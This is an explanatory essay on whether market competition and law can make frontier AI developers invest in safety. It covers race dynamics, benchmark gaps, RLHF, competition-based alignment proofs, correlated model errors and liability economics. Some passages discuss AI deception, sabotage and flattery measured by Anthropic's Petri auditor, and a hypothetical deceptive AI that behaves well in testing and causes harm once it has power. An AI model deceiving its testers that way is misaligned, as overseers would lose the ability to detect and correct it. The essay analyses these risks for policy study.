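# Can market competition and power be relied on to shape how advanced AI is built and used?

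## The claim, and the industry it is about

Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They raise money from investors, buy or rent very large numbers of specialised chips, train general-purpose models on them and sell access to those models. In nuclear energy, by contrast, the US government ran the Manhattan Project itself, and private firms came in only after the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) note in *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. With AI, commercial firms are leading development while the risks are still being discovered.

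Some people conclude from this that only power matters in AI and that markets drive the outcome, whatever anyone intends. They argue that a company's charter or an engineer's conscience changes little, because a company that puts anything ahead of winning loses its place to one that does not.

That view combines two claims. The descriptive claim is that competition and power determine what developers build, how fast they build it and who gets to use it. The evaluative claim is that the results are good enough for society to rely on, both in how widely people benefit and in safety. Safety here means preventing serious harm from an AI system through accident, misuse or loss of human control.

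A person can accept the descriptive half of the claim and reject the evaluative half. For example, price competition may fully explain why a utility built a coal-fired power station, but people downwind still breathe the smoke. The reverse is also possible. An economist might think that open competition between AI companies would serve the public well, but that chip export rules and defence contracts do more than customers to determine who builds what. So proof that a developer had no choice would not show that its product was safe, and a good safety record could have causes other than competition.

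### Externalities, public goods and races

An externality is a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on people who are not party to it, such as smoke from a factory. An AI model that a software firm pays for may also help a criminal break into a hospital's network, and neither the developer nor the firm pays for the damage unless some law makes them. Precautions against such harm are mostly up to the developer. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and notes that most risk management remains voluntary.

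Some safety work is also a public good, meaning that one firm's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can easily keep others from using it. A published method for detecting deception in models is an example. Suppose it costs 3 to develop and is worth 1 to each of ten developers. It is worth 10 in total, but no developer acting alone would pay 3 to gain 1.

Precautions require money and time. Gertz and Kilcrease cite reports that safeguards take up 5 to 16 percent of the computing power developers use to run leading models. The prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in economics, shows how two firms can both end up skimping on precautions. In this version, with invented profit figures, each firm either tests its new model for longer or releases it at once.

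| | Firm B tests for longer | Firm B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A tests for longer** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 4 |
| **Firm A releases at once** | A earns 4, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

Suppose two rival companies, A and B, each choose whether to test their AI for safety or hurry. If B tests, A earns 4 by hurrying and 3 by testing. If B hurries, A earns 2 by hurrying and 1 by testing. A earns more by hurrying whatever B does, and B faces the same choice, so both hurry and earn 2 when both could have earned 3. A race to the bottom works the same way, with each rival lowering its safety because any that doesn't will fall behind.

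The table leaves out the public. If each hasty release also does 3 units of damage to outsiders, the total payoff for everyone falls from 6 when both firms test to minus 2 when both hurry. The externality is a separate problem from the dilemma, because the two firms could resolve the dilemma by agreement and still leave outsiders to bear harm that neither firm pays for.

The payoffs can also change. Hurrying is worth 1 more to each firm than being careful, whatever its rival does, so a reward for care or a penalty for haste reverses the result if it is larger than 1. Customers could reverse it by paying a careful firm 2 extra, and a court could do so by fining a hasty firm 2. When buyers, recruits or the public supply the reward, and rivals each raise their safety to win it, the result is a race to the top.

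The competitive pressure on firms in a race depends on how close they are. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI and later joined Google DeepMind, defines this pressure as how much a firm's chance of winning rises with a little more investment, while its rival's investment stays fixed. If *p*(*x*, *y*) is a firm's chance of winning when it invests *x* and its rival invests *y*, the pressure on it is ∂*p*/∂*x*. The pressure is zero if a lottery decides the winner, and close to zero for a firm so far ahead or behind that extra effort makes little difference. It can be high when rivals are closely matched.

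As competitive pressure rises, Dafoe expects some firms to drop out and the rest to put more money and time into winning and less into everything else. If customers want a product that does not fail, reliability helps a firm win, so his claim about safety covers only the precautions that do nothing for performance. A firm may cut these even when it endangers only itself. Anything that raises one firm's chance of winning lowers its rival's, so together the firms invest more in winning than is best for them all, much as bidders overspend in an auction where the losers must also pay.

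### The frontier developers in late 2026

By Dafoe's definition, the pressure on AI developers depends on how far apart they are. Gertz and Kilcrease place OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) at the frontier, the highest level of capability any model has reached. They list Meta, xAI (now part of SpaceX), Alibaba and DeepSeek as contenders. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the competition a two-horse race between OpenAI and Anthropic.

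Few industries release new products as fast as these companies release models. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a report in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, counts 44 major models released by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in 2026 as of 18 November, 12 of them in the previous six weeks. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that all three frontier developers released new flagships between 9 and 18 November.

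The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, is the most useful measure of the gaps between companies' models. Epoch AI, the research institute that produces it, finds that the best score rises by about 14 points a year, so one point represents a little under four weeks of progress. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, a gap of about seven weeks. Parekh reports that by late November the two companies' best public models both scored about 174.

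If those scores are on the same scale, the frontier rose eight points in about eleven weeks that autumn, or roughly one point every ten days, which is far above the usual rate. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7, with an uncertainty of about three points either way. Claude Fable 5 took the record from it in June 2026 with 162.5, which is within that uncertainty.

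Other measures also show the leading companies close together. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports ratings from a website where people choose the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means that voters would prefer its model about 53 times in 100. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reports that in August SpaceX's Grok 4.6 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then about a month old, on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the gap widened again. In November Claude Fable 5.2 moved ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the same index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

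The leading AI model now changes often. GPT-4 led the Capabilities Index for about a year, the news site The Decoder reports, but since February 2024 the lead has changed 17 times, and the median model has held it for about seven weeks. Companies tend to keep the lead longer than individual models do. OpenAI's models set six of the eight successive records that Epoch AI lists from August 2025 to June 2026, and Google's and Anthropic's set one each.

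Which developer ranks first depends on the task. Lee found GPT-6 Astra ahead in mathematics and Claude Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering. Public scores also cover only the models that companies have released, so the actual gap between two developers may differ from the published one. Parekh describes a chart from OpenAI on which an unreleased internal model already beats GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's November flagship, at predicting text.

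It is hard for companies outside this group to catch up. Gertz and Kilcrease name computing power and talent as the main barriers, with some engineers paid hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Most of the advanced chips are designed by Nvidia and made by TSMC in Taiwan. Nvidia also invests in three of its customers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Google designs its own chips, runs its own data centres and can fund AI from its other businesses.

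These conditions may not last. Gertz and Kilcrease consider two extremes. In one, a developer might achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human work, and turn a small lead into a monopoly. In the other, low-cost imitators might catch up so quickly that models become a commodity. They think continued rivalry among a handful of firms is perhaps the most likely outcome.

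### What customers buy, and why the newest model matters

Gertz and Kilcrease divide demand for AI into four markets:

- businesses, which mostly use AI to write software and automate back-office work;
- consumers, who pay small subscriptions or bring in advertising revenue;
- governments, including their armed forces and police;
- the developers themselves, who use their own models to write code for the next ones, and could also use them to place advertisements or pick stocks.

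Industry insiders expect businesses to become the largest source of revenue. Anthropic already earns most of its revenue from them, while OpenAI still relies more on consumers. According to Parekh, Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion in November 2026, and OpenAI's was on course to reach about $70 billion. Both are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Anthropic went public that November, and OpenAI plans to follow in 2027.

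Business customers have moved towards the strongest models. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026) reports that requests to its frontier models per active business user grew 3.5-fold between 20 April and 22 November, while all requests grew 1.4-fold. The share going to frontier models rose about 2.5-fold. These are OpenAI's figures about its own product, and they only partly link the shift to better performance. Use tended to grow faster in the kinds of department where the July model had improved more, but the correlation was 0.34, which could easily arise by chance with only 19 kinds of department.

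AI products could still be much better. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee.

Not every customer wants the best model. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers* (October 2026) reports that programmers are losing interest in the most advanced models. Much of the competition comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to an analysis cited by Gertz and Kilcrease, open-weight models have about 30 percent of the market and cost roughly 90 percent less than comparable closed models.

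Cheap alternatives push down the price of older models, so a developer's income depends more on having a recent top model. Gertz and Kilcrease describe a cycle in which a developer spends heavily to train a model, and within a few months a rival releases a better one and an open-weight model of similar quality appears. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months on the Capabilities Index since January 2026. Close rivals also undercut each other. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored within one point of Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis (2026) index and cost $1.04 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5. TecAdmin records that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November at a price a fifth lower than Fable 5.1's, and that OpenAI matched the new list price with GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later.

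A developer can therefore charge a premium for about four months before a free substitute arrives. If its rivals do not wait, an extra month of testing uses up about a quarter of that time. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that it would be disastrous for frontier developers' margins if open models stayed close enough to turn the whole business into a commodity. Those margins help pay for the next model.

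### Five positions

Few people who study the industry deny that this pressure exists. They disagree about whether it determines what developers do, and about who, if anyone, can change the incentives so that developers gain more from being careful than from rushing. Five positions cover most of the debate.

| Position | What drives outcomes | What its holders would rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Markets | Customers and investors, who choose between competing developers | Competition, because unsafe products lose business |
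| Law that corrects markets | Profit, including whatever costs the law attaches to harm | Liability, disclosure and safety rules that make developers pay for damage to outsiders |
| Collective restraint of the race | Fear of falling behind, which pushes each developer to go faster than it would choose to alone | Agreements between companies and between governments to slow down together |
| Power | Control of chips, money and force, and the survival of whoever puts winning first | Strength: holding power, or balancing it against the power of others |
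| Leadership by a careful company | Competition, on terms that a leading developer can shift by example | A safety-minded developer at the frontier whose practices rivals have reason to copy |

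## The case that markets reward safe AI

Suppose a company is considering using an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to pay its suppliers. The agent saves $100 on every job. On one job in a hundred, it pays the wrong firm or sends customer records to a stranger, and each failure costs $20,000. That is an average loss of $200 a job, so the company should refuse the agent even if it were free. A more capable agent that saves $150 but fails as often would still lose the company money. If the developer instead cuts the first agent's failures to one job in a thousand, the average loss falls to $20 and the agent is worth $80 a job.

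Defenders of markets expect competition to make AI safer. An AI that ignores instructions, leaks data or fails unpredictably is a poor product, and it can do more damage as its owner trusts it with more. Developers therefore have a selfish reason to work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend. If one developer offers a more dependable model, its rivals must match it or lose the customers with the most valuable work.

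### A safety technique that sold

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, began as safety research. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train AI systems towards goals that nobody could write as a formula. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip looked more like a backflip. A separate model learned to predict the answers, and the researchers trained the robot using those predictions as its score.

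Language models had the same problem, because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was trained only to continue text, so it might follow a question with more questions. OpenAI asked people to rank the model's answers, then trained it to produce answers like the ones they ranked highly. In 2022 the company reported that people preferred a model trained this way to the original GPT-3, although the original was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, which it released that November.

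In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that alignment has reduced harmful and biased outputs and has been instrumental in bringing language models to market. They doubt, however, that it can do much to stop criminals from misusing AI.

But RLHF can only correct faults that people notice. If the people ranking the answers enjoy flattery or miss a confidently stated mistake, the training rewards these faults.

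### Better tests

Will Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that competition has also produced better ways to find misbehaviour. His main example is Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic. One AI model holds realistic conversations with the model under test and tries to draw out deception, flattery, sabotage or help with misuse. Another model then scores the result. Rinehart quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, as saying his team now has "an alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning a number it can improve step by step.

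On that measure, misaligned behaviour fell substantially over 2025. Google and OpenAI made significant progress as well as Anthropic, and xAI was the exception.

The trend fits Rinehart's argument but doesn't prove it. Better research methods, or staff who care about safety, could have produced the same fall, and he has no AI industry with less competition to compare. xAI also fits his argument poorly, because people liked its model's answers despite a poor record on alignment. The model came second in Stanford HAI's public ratings in March 2026.

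Rinehart takes his broader view of risk from *Searching for Safety*, by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. Wildavsky thought that people often learn what is safe only by trying things and correcting their mistakes. In his view, each correction makes the next one faster, and a society can't keep learning if it stops trying things. Rinehart admits that this process may not keep up with AI, and that the progress of 2025 may not last through the next tenfold jump in capability. Wildavsky's approach also works only if people can notice and survive their mistakes.

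### Caution among buyers

Narayanan and Kapoor expect buyers to be cautious about adopting AI where mistakes have serious consequences. They looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, and Narayanan and Kapoor give safety as a major reason, because complex models are harder to test. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop because each round of trials could be only slightly riskier than the last. For similar reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor think companies will keep people in control of advanced AI. They write that poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense".

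Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from self-driving car companies. Waymo had a reputation for caution and became the leader in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse safety results and was about to shut down when they wrote. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax, and Uber had to sell it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that the companies' safety records helped cause these outcomes.

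Regulators applied pressure as well as customers, however. According to the essay itself, Cruise fell behind Waymo largely because it lost its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor call the role of regulation small but helpful, which seems too modest given how much the loss of the licence did to remove a competitor. They also say that regulators often enforce the slow pace of adoption in high-risk fields, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medical devices.

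*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to the essay, agrees that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact. Another difficulty is that developers sell the same general-purpose model to everyone, so a fraudster can start using it on the day it comes out even if a hospital takes five years to decide whether to trust it.

### Whose values an AI ends up with

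Some defenders of the market position expect AI to improve gradually, with several companies selling similar systems at each stage. No system would then stand out as the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. These defenders therefore disagree with the many people who worry that a single team will build the first AGI and that the team's values will then shape the future. A company that gives its AI values that customers dislike will lose those customers to a rival, and laws and institutions limit what any company can sell. Customers and law already shaped commercial products such as GPT-4, and these defenders see no reason for that to stop as the products get better.

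If they are right, market structure and the law matter much more than the morals of OpenAI's chief executive or anyone else in his position.

The argument depends on customers being able to switch developers. Training a frontier model is so expensive that the industry could shrink to one or two firms, and a government could take over development. Supporters of the argument accept that developers' values would matter more in those cases. They also assume that someone has solved the technical problem of giving an AI the values its developer chooses, but even with that problem solved, customers will mostly ask for an AI that serves them.

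### Biased advisers that keep each other honest

Competition might help users even if no developer builds an AI that is on their side. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that it can under certain conditions. In its example, a doctor takes advice from AIs that drug makers built or sponsored. Each AI favours treatments that work, but also its sponsor's drugs. Drug makers gain sales at each other's expense, so the biases cancel out when the doctor averages the AIs' interests.

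The general condition is that the user's interests lie within the convex hull of the AIs' interests. If each AI's interests are a point on a map, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points, and it contains every weighted average of them. The user's interests can meet this condition even if they are far from those of every individual AI.

The following example adds an insurer to the doctor's story, with invented numbers. The map's first coordinate is what an AI's owner gains when the doctor prescribes brand A, or loses when she prescribes brand B. The second is what the owner gains from needless scans.

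- Maker A also owns scanning clinics, so its AI is at (2, 1).
- Maker B owns clinics too, and its AI is at (−2, 1).
- The insurer has to pay for scans, which puts its AI at (0, −1).
- The doctor cares only about the patient and is at (0, 0).

The doctor's position, (0, 0), is the sum of a quarter of maker A's position, a quarter of maker B's and half of the insurer's, so the doctor is inside the triangle. The table shows what each party gets from four kinds of advice if every AI counts the patient's benefit in full and then adds its owner's bias.

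| Advice the doctor follows | Patient (and doctor) | Maker A | Maker B | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Right treatment, needless scans | 9.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 8.5 |
| Brand A, needless scans | 9 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Brand B, needless scans | 9 | 8 | 12 | 8 |

Suppose the doctor follows maker A's AI, which recommends brand A and needless scans. Maker B and the insurer each get 8, but each would get 10 if she chose the right treatment. Either of them can lead her to that choice by making its own AI honest, because she compares the AIs' records and switches to the one that serves her patients best. The two drug makers might both accept AIs that stop favoring brands but still recommend needless scans, which would give them 10.5 each. But the insurer would then get only 8.5, so it would offer honest advice.

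The proof for any number of AIs follows the same reasoning:

1. Suppose that no provider can gain by changing its own AI while the others stay the same, a situation called a Nash equilibrium. Suppose also that the user does worse than she would with a perfectly aligned AI.
2. Any provider could copy the behaviour of that aligned AI, and the user would switch to it.
3. Since no provider gains by doing so, each must do at least as well now as it would if the user had aligned advice.
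4. The same must then be true of any weighted average of the providers' interests.
5. One of those averages is the same as the user's interests, so she cannot be worse off than with aligned advice. This contradicts the first step.

The match does not have to be perfect. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be what the user gets from action *a* when the facts are *y*, and let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be what provider *i* gets. The condition is that there are weights *w*ᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

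|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε

for every action and every set of facts. In any equilibrium the user then gets at least what a perfectly aligned AI would give her, minus 2ε. The error counts twice because the average can overrate the present outcome by ε and underrate the aligned one by ε.

Having advisers with different biases is not enough by itself. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, and receives a payoff of 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The accused is guilty with probability 2/3. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor calls everyone guilty and the defence lawyer calls half of the guilty innocent. The judge then gets 5/3 on average, even though her interests are the sum of the two lawyers' interests. If the lawyers take each other into account, she gets the full 2 in every equilibrium.

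The guarantee that the user does well by choosing the single best AI relies on several assumptions:

- The user can work out how well each AI would serve her, and uses the one she picks as well as possible.
- Providers fix their AIs' behaviour in advance, as they do when they release a trained model. An AI that keeps adapting to its users may not fit.
- All providers have the same information, and each is able to offer the behaviour of an aligned AI.
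- Providers reach an equilibrium, although finding one is computationally hard even in simpler games.
- Providers care about what the user does, and gain nothing just from being chosen.
- There is one user, or many users who all want the same thing.

Real products have millions of users who want different things. A follow-up paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), finds that a similar guarantee can hold for each user if providers tailor their AIs to individuals, but can fail if each provider offers everyone the same model. In one example with two providers and two users, each provider wants to inform one user but cares more about keeping the other uninformed. Since each provider has to tell both users the same thing, both providers reveal nothing. The same constraint applies to open-weight models, because everyone downloads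 the same file.

### When every model has the same flaw

Suppose the insurer in the example buys some scanning clinics, and its AI moves from (0, −1) to (0, 1). All three owners now profit from needless scans, and every weighted average of their interests favors the scans too, so the doctor is outside the rubber band. Each owner gets 10.5 when she orders needless scans and 10 when she doesn't, so all three AIs can keep recommending them and no owner gains from honesty. Adding more AIs with the same interest would make no difference. The scans could harm the patient by almost a full point before any owner gained from honesty.

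Shared flaws also undermine a more hopeful reason for expecting the condition to hold. Collina and colleagues suggest that developers might all aim at the user's interests and miss in random directions, in which case the misses would cancel out in a large enough group. They give a formula for how many AIs are enough:

*k* > [ln(2 × actions × states) − ln δ] / 2ε²

Here δ is the accepted chance of failure. With ten possible actions, ten possible states of the world, an error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a 5 percent chance of failure, the formula gives 415 AIs. That number is always sufficient, but fewer might be enough. However, only a handful of developers are at or near the frontier, and the formula assumes that their mistakes are independent.

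The same team's experiments look encouraging, but they measured average error, while the theorem needs a limit on the worst error. The team had a language model rate 1,000 moral scenarios, then rate them again under 100 reworded versions of its instructions. The best weighted mix of the 100 had about half the error of the best single version. However, one model produced all of these ratings, including the ones the mix had to match, so this test would not reveal a flaw in that model. In a test against film ratings by real people, the best mix cut the error by more than 70 percent. Mixes of nine language models also matched people's answers to opinion surveys better than any one model did.

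Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes matched, even across companies.

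Forecasting errors show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It lists overlapping training data and RLHF among the possible causes. If RLHF is a cause, the technique that made these models commercially useful also made them more alike.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that some questions are hard for every model, so how much of this agreement is excessive depends on the baseline. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allows for this with a score on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. Tieman and Markou used a compression program to compare patterns in the writing of 38 models. The pairs with the most similar patterns scored 0.167 for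 shared mistakes, and the least similar pairs scored 0.086. Using models that differ from each other therefore seems to reduce shared mistakes, but buying from two companies does not guarantee that their models differ.

Wrong answers on a test are only indirect evidence about an AI's goals, but they are more directly relevant to automated auditing. Kim and colleagues found that when one model grades another, it marks their shared mistakes as correct. An auditor like Petri could similarly miss flaws it shares with the model it audits.

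### What a buyer can see

The market case is strongest for faults that show up in ordinary use. A company that tries out the supplier-paying agent on 1,000 jobs will see about ten failures and send it back. Users could also see that Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, which its developers had apparently not expected people to have. Developers who want to keep such customers have good reason to fix these faults, and RLHF shows that they can make money by doing so.

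Rare failures are harder to catch. A different agent might fail on only one job in 100,000, at a cost of $50 million each time. Its average loss is $500 a job, compared with $200 for the first agent. But a company that tries it on 1,000 jobs has a 99 percent chance of seeing no failures, and may well pay more for it than for a safer rival.

Expert buyers can also miss common faults. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One clue it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Harm from social media is even harder to trace. Researchers still disagree about how much of it the recommendation algorithms cause, and customers can hardly punish a company for harm that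 nobody can show it caused.

A deceptive AI would be the hardest case, because it would behave well during testing and cause harm only once it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix, partly with the help of AI. They may be right, but developers would have to find the deception themselves, since customers would see only good behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that a company could become so large that its failure would do enormous damage before the market could punish it.

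When the harm falls on someone other than the buyer, as with a phishing email sent to a stranger, the buyer may have no reason to pay extra to prevent it, even if they know about it.

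## The case that law must make competition reward safety

An AI developer has little financial reason to protect a stranger from a phishing email written with its model, whether or not it has rivals. People who want the law to correct markets start from this problem. They agree that developers follow profit, and they want courts and regulators to make carelessness so expensive that the safer choice is also the profitable one.

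Say a developer is deciding whether to hold back a new model for more safety work. The delay would cost it $2 billion and cut the chance of a $1 trillion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. If the accident happened, the developer would bear 5 percent of the damage, or $50 billion, and other people would bear the rest.

Waiting saves the developer 1 percent of $50 billion on average, or $0.5 billion. It saves society as a whole 1 percent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. The developer would be $1.5 billion worse off if it waited, so it releases the model, even though the delay would save society five times the $2 billion it costs.

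In general, a developer that cares only about profit waits if

*s* × Δ*p* × *H* > *C*

where *s* is its share of the damage, Δ*p* is the fall in the chance of an accident, *H* is the total damage and *C* is the cost of waiting. Society is better off if Δ*p* × *H* > *C*. In the example, the developer would have to bear more than 20 percent of the damage before waiting paid. Rivals can make *C* larger, because customers may leave during the delay, but that is a separate distortion. This developer goes too fast without it.

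### Why developers bear so little of the damage

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats harm to outsiders as a standard market failure and gives the example of AI tools that make fake sexual images of real people. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that the product's price does not reflect. Companies have even less reason to prevent harm that is delayed, hard to trace or spread thinly across many people.

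Victims can already sue under ordinary law, but according to the report, this is probably not enough. They would have to link their injury to a particular design choice, and the company holds most of the information about those choices. Responsibility may also be split among the developer, the firm that built an application on the model, the business that deployed it and the person who used it.

Buyers can't reward safety they can't judge, such as protection against the rare failures described earlier. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that developers can also misjudge their own products, and will then invest less in safety than their customers want.

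Safety research has a different problem, because rivals can copy it for free. In the earlier example, the method for detecting deception cost 3 but was worth only 1 to each developer, so a subsidy of just over 2 would lead one of them to develop it.

Finally, no company can pay more than it owns. If the developer in the example has $50 billion in total, it could pay only 5 percent of the $1 trillion, even if a court ordered it to pay the whole amount. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. One anonymous expert, quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, applies the point to human extinction and calls the result "privatized profits but socialized harms". The expert says a developer could earn trillions from very powerful AI, but nobody would be left to sue it if that AI killed everyone.

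No one knows how much safety work goes undone for these reasons. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) relied on economic theory and studies of other industries because there were no direct studies of safety spending in the AI market.

### Who pays for safety in a supply chain

Profit does pay for some safety, and a formal model can show where it runs short. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies one company that provides a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. His example is travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking damages the agency's reputation. Events unfold in four steps:

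1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

An agency's cost per sale, apart from the fee, is

*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* measures how much accidents can add to that cost. The provider supplies *n* units of safety data and the agency supplies *k*. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the provider's general data carries over to the agency's work. β reflects how quickly accidents fall as the data grows.

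Tsoy finds that the agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take customers from the others. The agency counts those customers as a gain, but the industry as a whole only moves them around. With *m* agencies whose products have a similarity of γ (near 0 for unrelated products and near 1 for almost identical ones), an agency's own gain from lower costs exceeds the industry's gain by a factor of

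(2 + γ(*m* − 2)) / (2 − γ)

With five agencies and γ = 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. If β is 1, each agency aims for about 1.5 times the amount of safety training that would maximize the industry's profits.

That is a low standard for society, however. Once Tsoy adds what customers gain from cheaper and better products, the ideal amount rises, and the five agencies fall about 3 percent short of it. With γ = 0.8, they would exceed it by about 9 percent. Neither figure includes harm to outsiders. More competition can also reduce safety in the model, because each extra agency shrinks the others' profits and gives them less reason to invest.

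The provider may invest too little in safety training even by the industry's own standard. Its training helps every agency, but the provider receives only part of the benefit through its fees. If it charges a flat subscription, gets half the benefit and ρ is 0.5, it does a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry. The agencies would be willing to pay it to do more, but each bargains alone.

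As long as the agencies do some training themselves, they make up for whatever the provider leaves out. The chatbots end up just as safe, but the industry pays for the same work several times. A person who uses the provider's model directly has no agency to do the missing training.

Tsoy also adds regulation to the model. A minimum safety standard never reduces the total amount of safety training, whether it applies to the provider or to the agencies. An earlier model by Benjamin Laufer and colleagues, with one provider and one firm, found that weak regulation could backfire. In Tsoy's model, the danger is strict regulation, which can drive the provider out of the market or lead agencies to stop using AI. Fines increase safety but reduce profits, while subsidies increase both at the taxpayer's expense.

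Tsoy's result on liability is relevant to the worry about split responsibility. In his model, if the law moves part of an existing liability from the agencies to the provider, the provider raises its fees by the same amount and nobody's safety training changes. Safety training depends on the total bill for accidents, however it is split. This assumes that everyone can pay, and Tsoy leaves out catastrophes, so the model is of little use for analyzing the trillion-dollar accident.

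### Liability, and fines for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants to directly increase the share of the damage that developers pay for. His forum post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* describes two gaps in American law. Victims usually have to prove negligence, meaning the developer failed to take reasonable care, and courts can award only limited punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's actual loss.

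Weil proposes strict liability to address the first gap. Under this rule, a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American law already applies strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a person who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger must pay for injuries even after taking reasonable precautions. He thinks frontier AI development belongs in the same class.

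Strict liability would make developers pay for more of the harm they cause when victims cannot prove negligence, but not when the developer has run out of money. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He would therefore let courts make companies pay for that risk earlier, by awarding punitive damages for near misses. These are accidents small enough for the company to afford, caused by a fault that could have led to a catastrophe.

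The trillion-dollar example shows how this could work. The developer owns $50 billion, so $950 billion of the damage would go unpaid. If there are 200 near misses for every full disaster, dividing the unpaid damage among them gives punitive damages of $4.75 billion each. At a 2 percent risk of disaster, the developer can expect four near misses, costing $19 billion. Delaying cuts the risk to 1 percent and halves that cost, saving the developer $9.5 billion on top of the original $0.5 billion. The total saving of $10 billion equals society's gain from the delay, so the developer waits.

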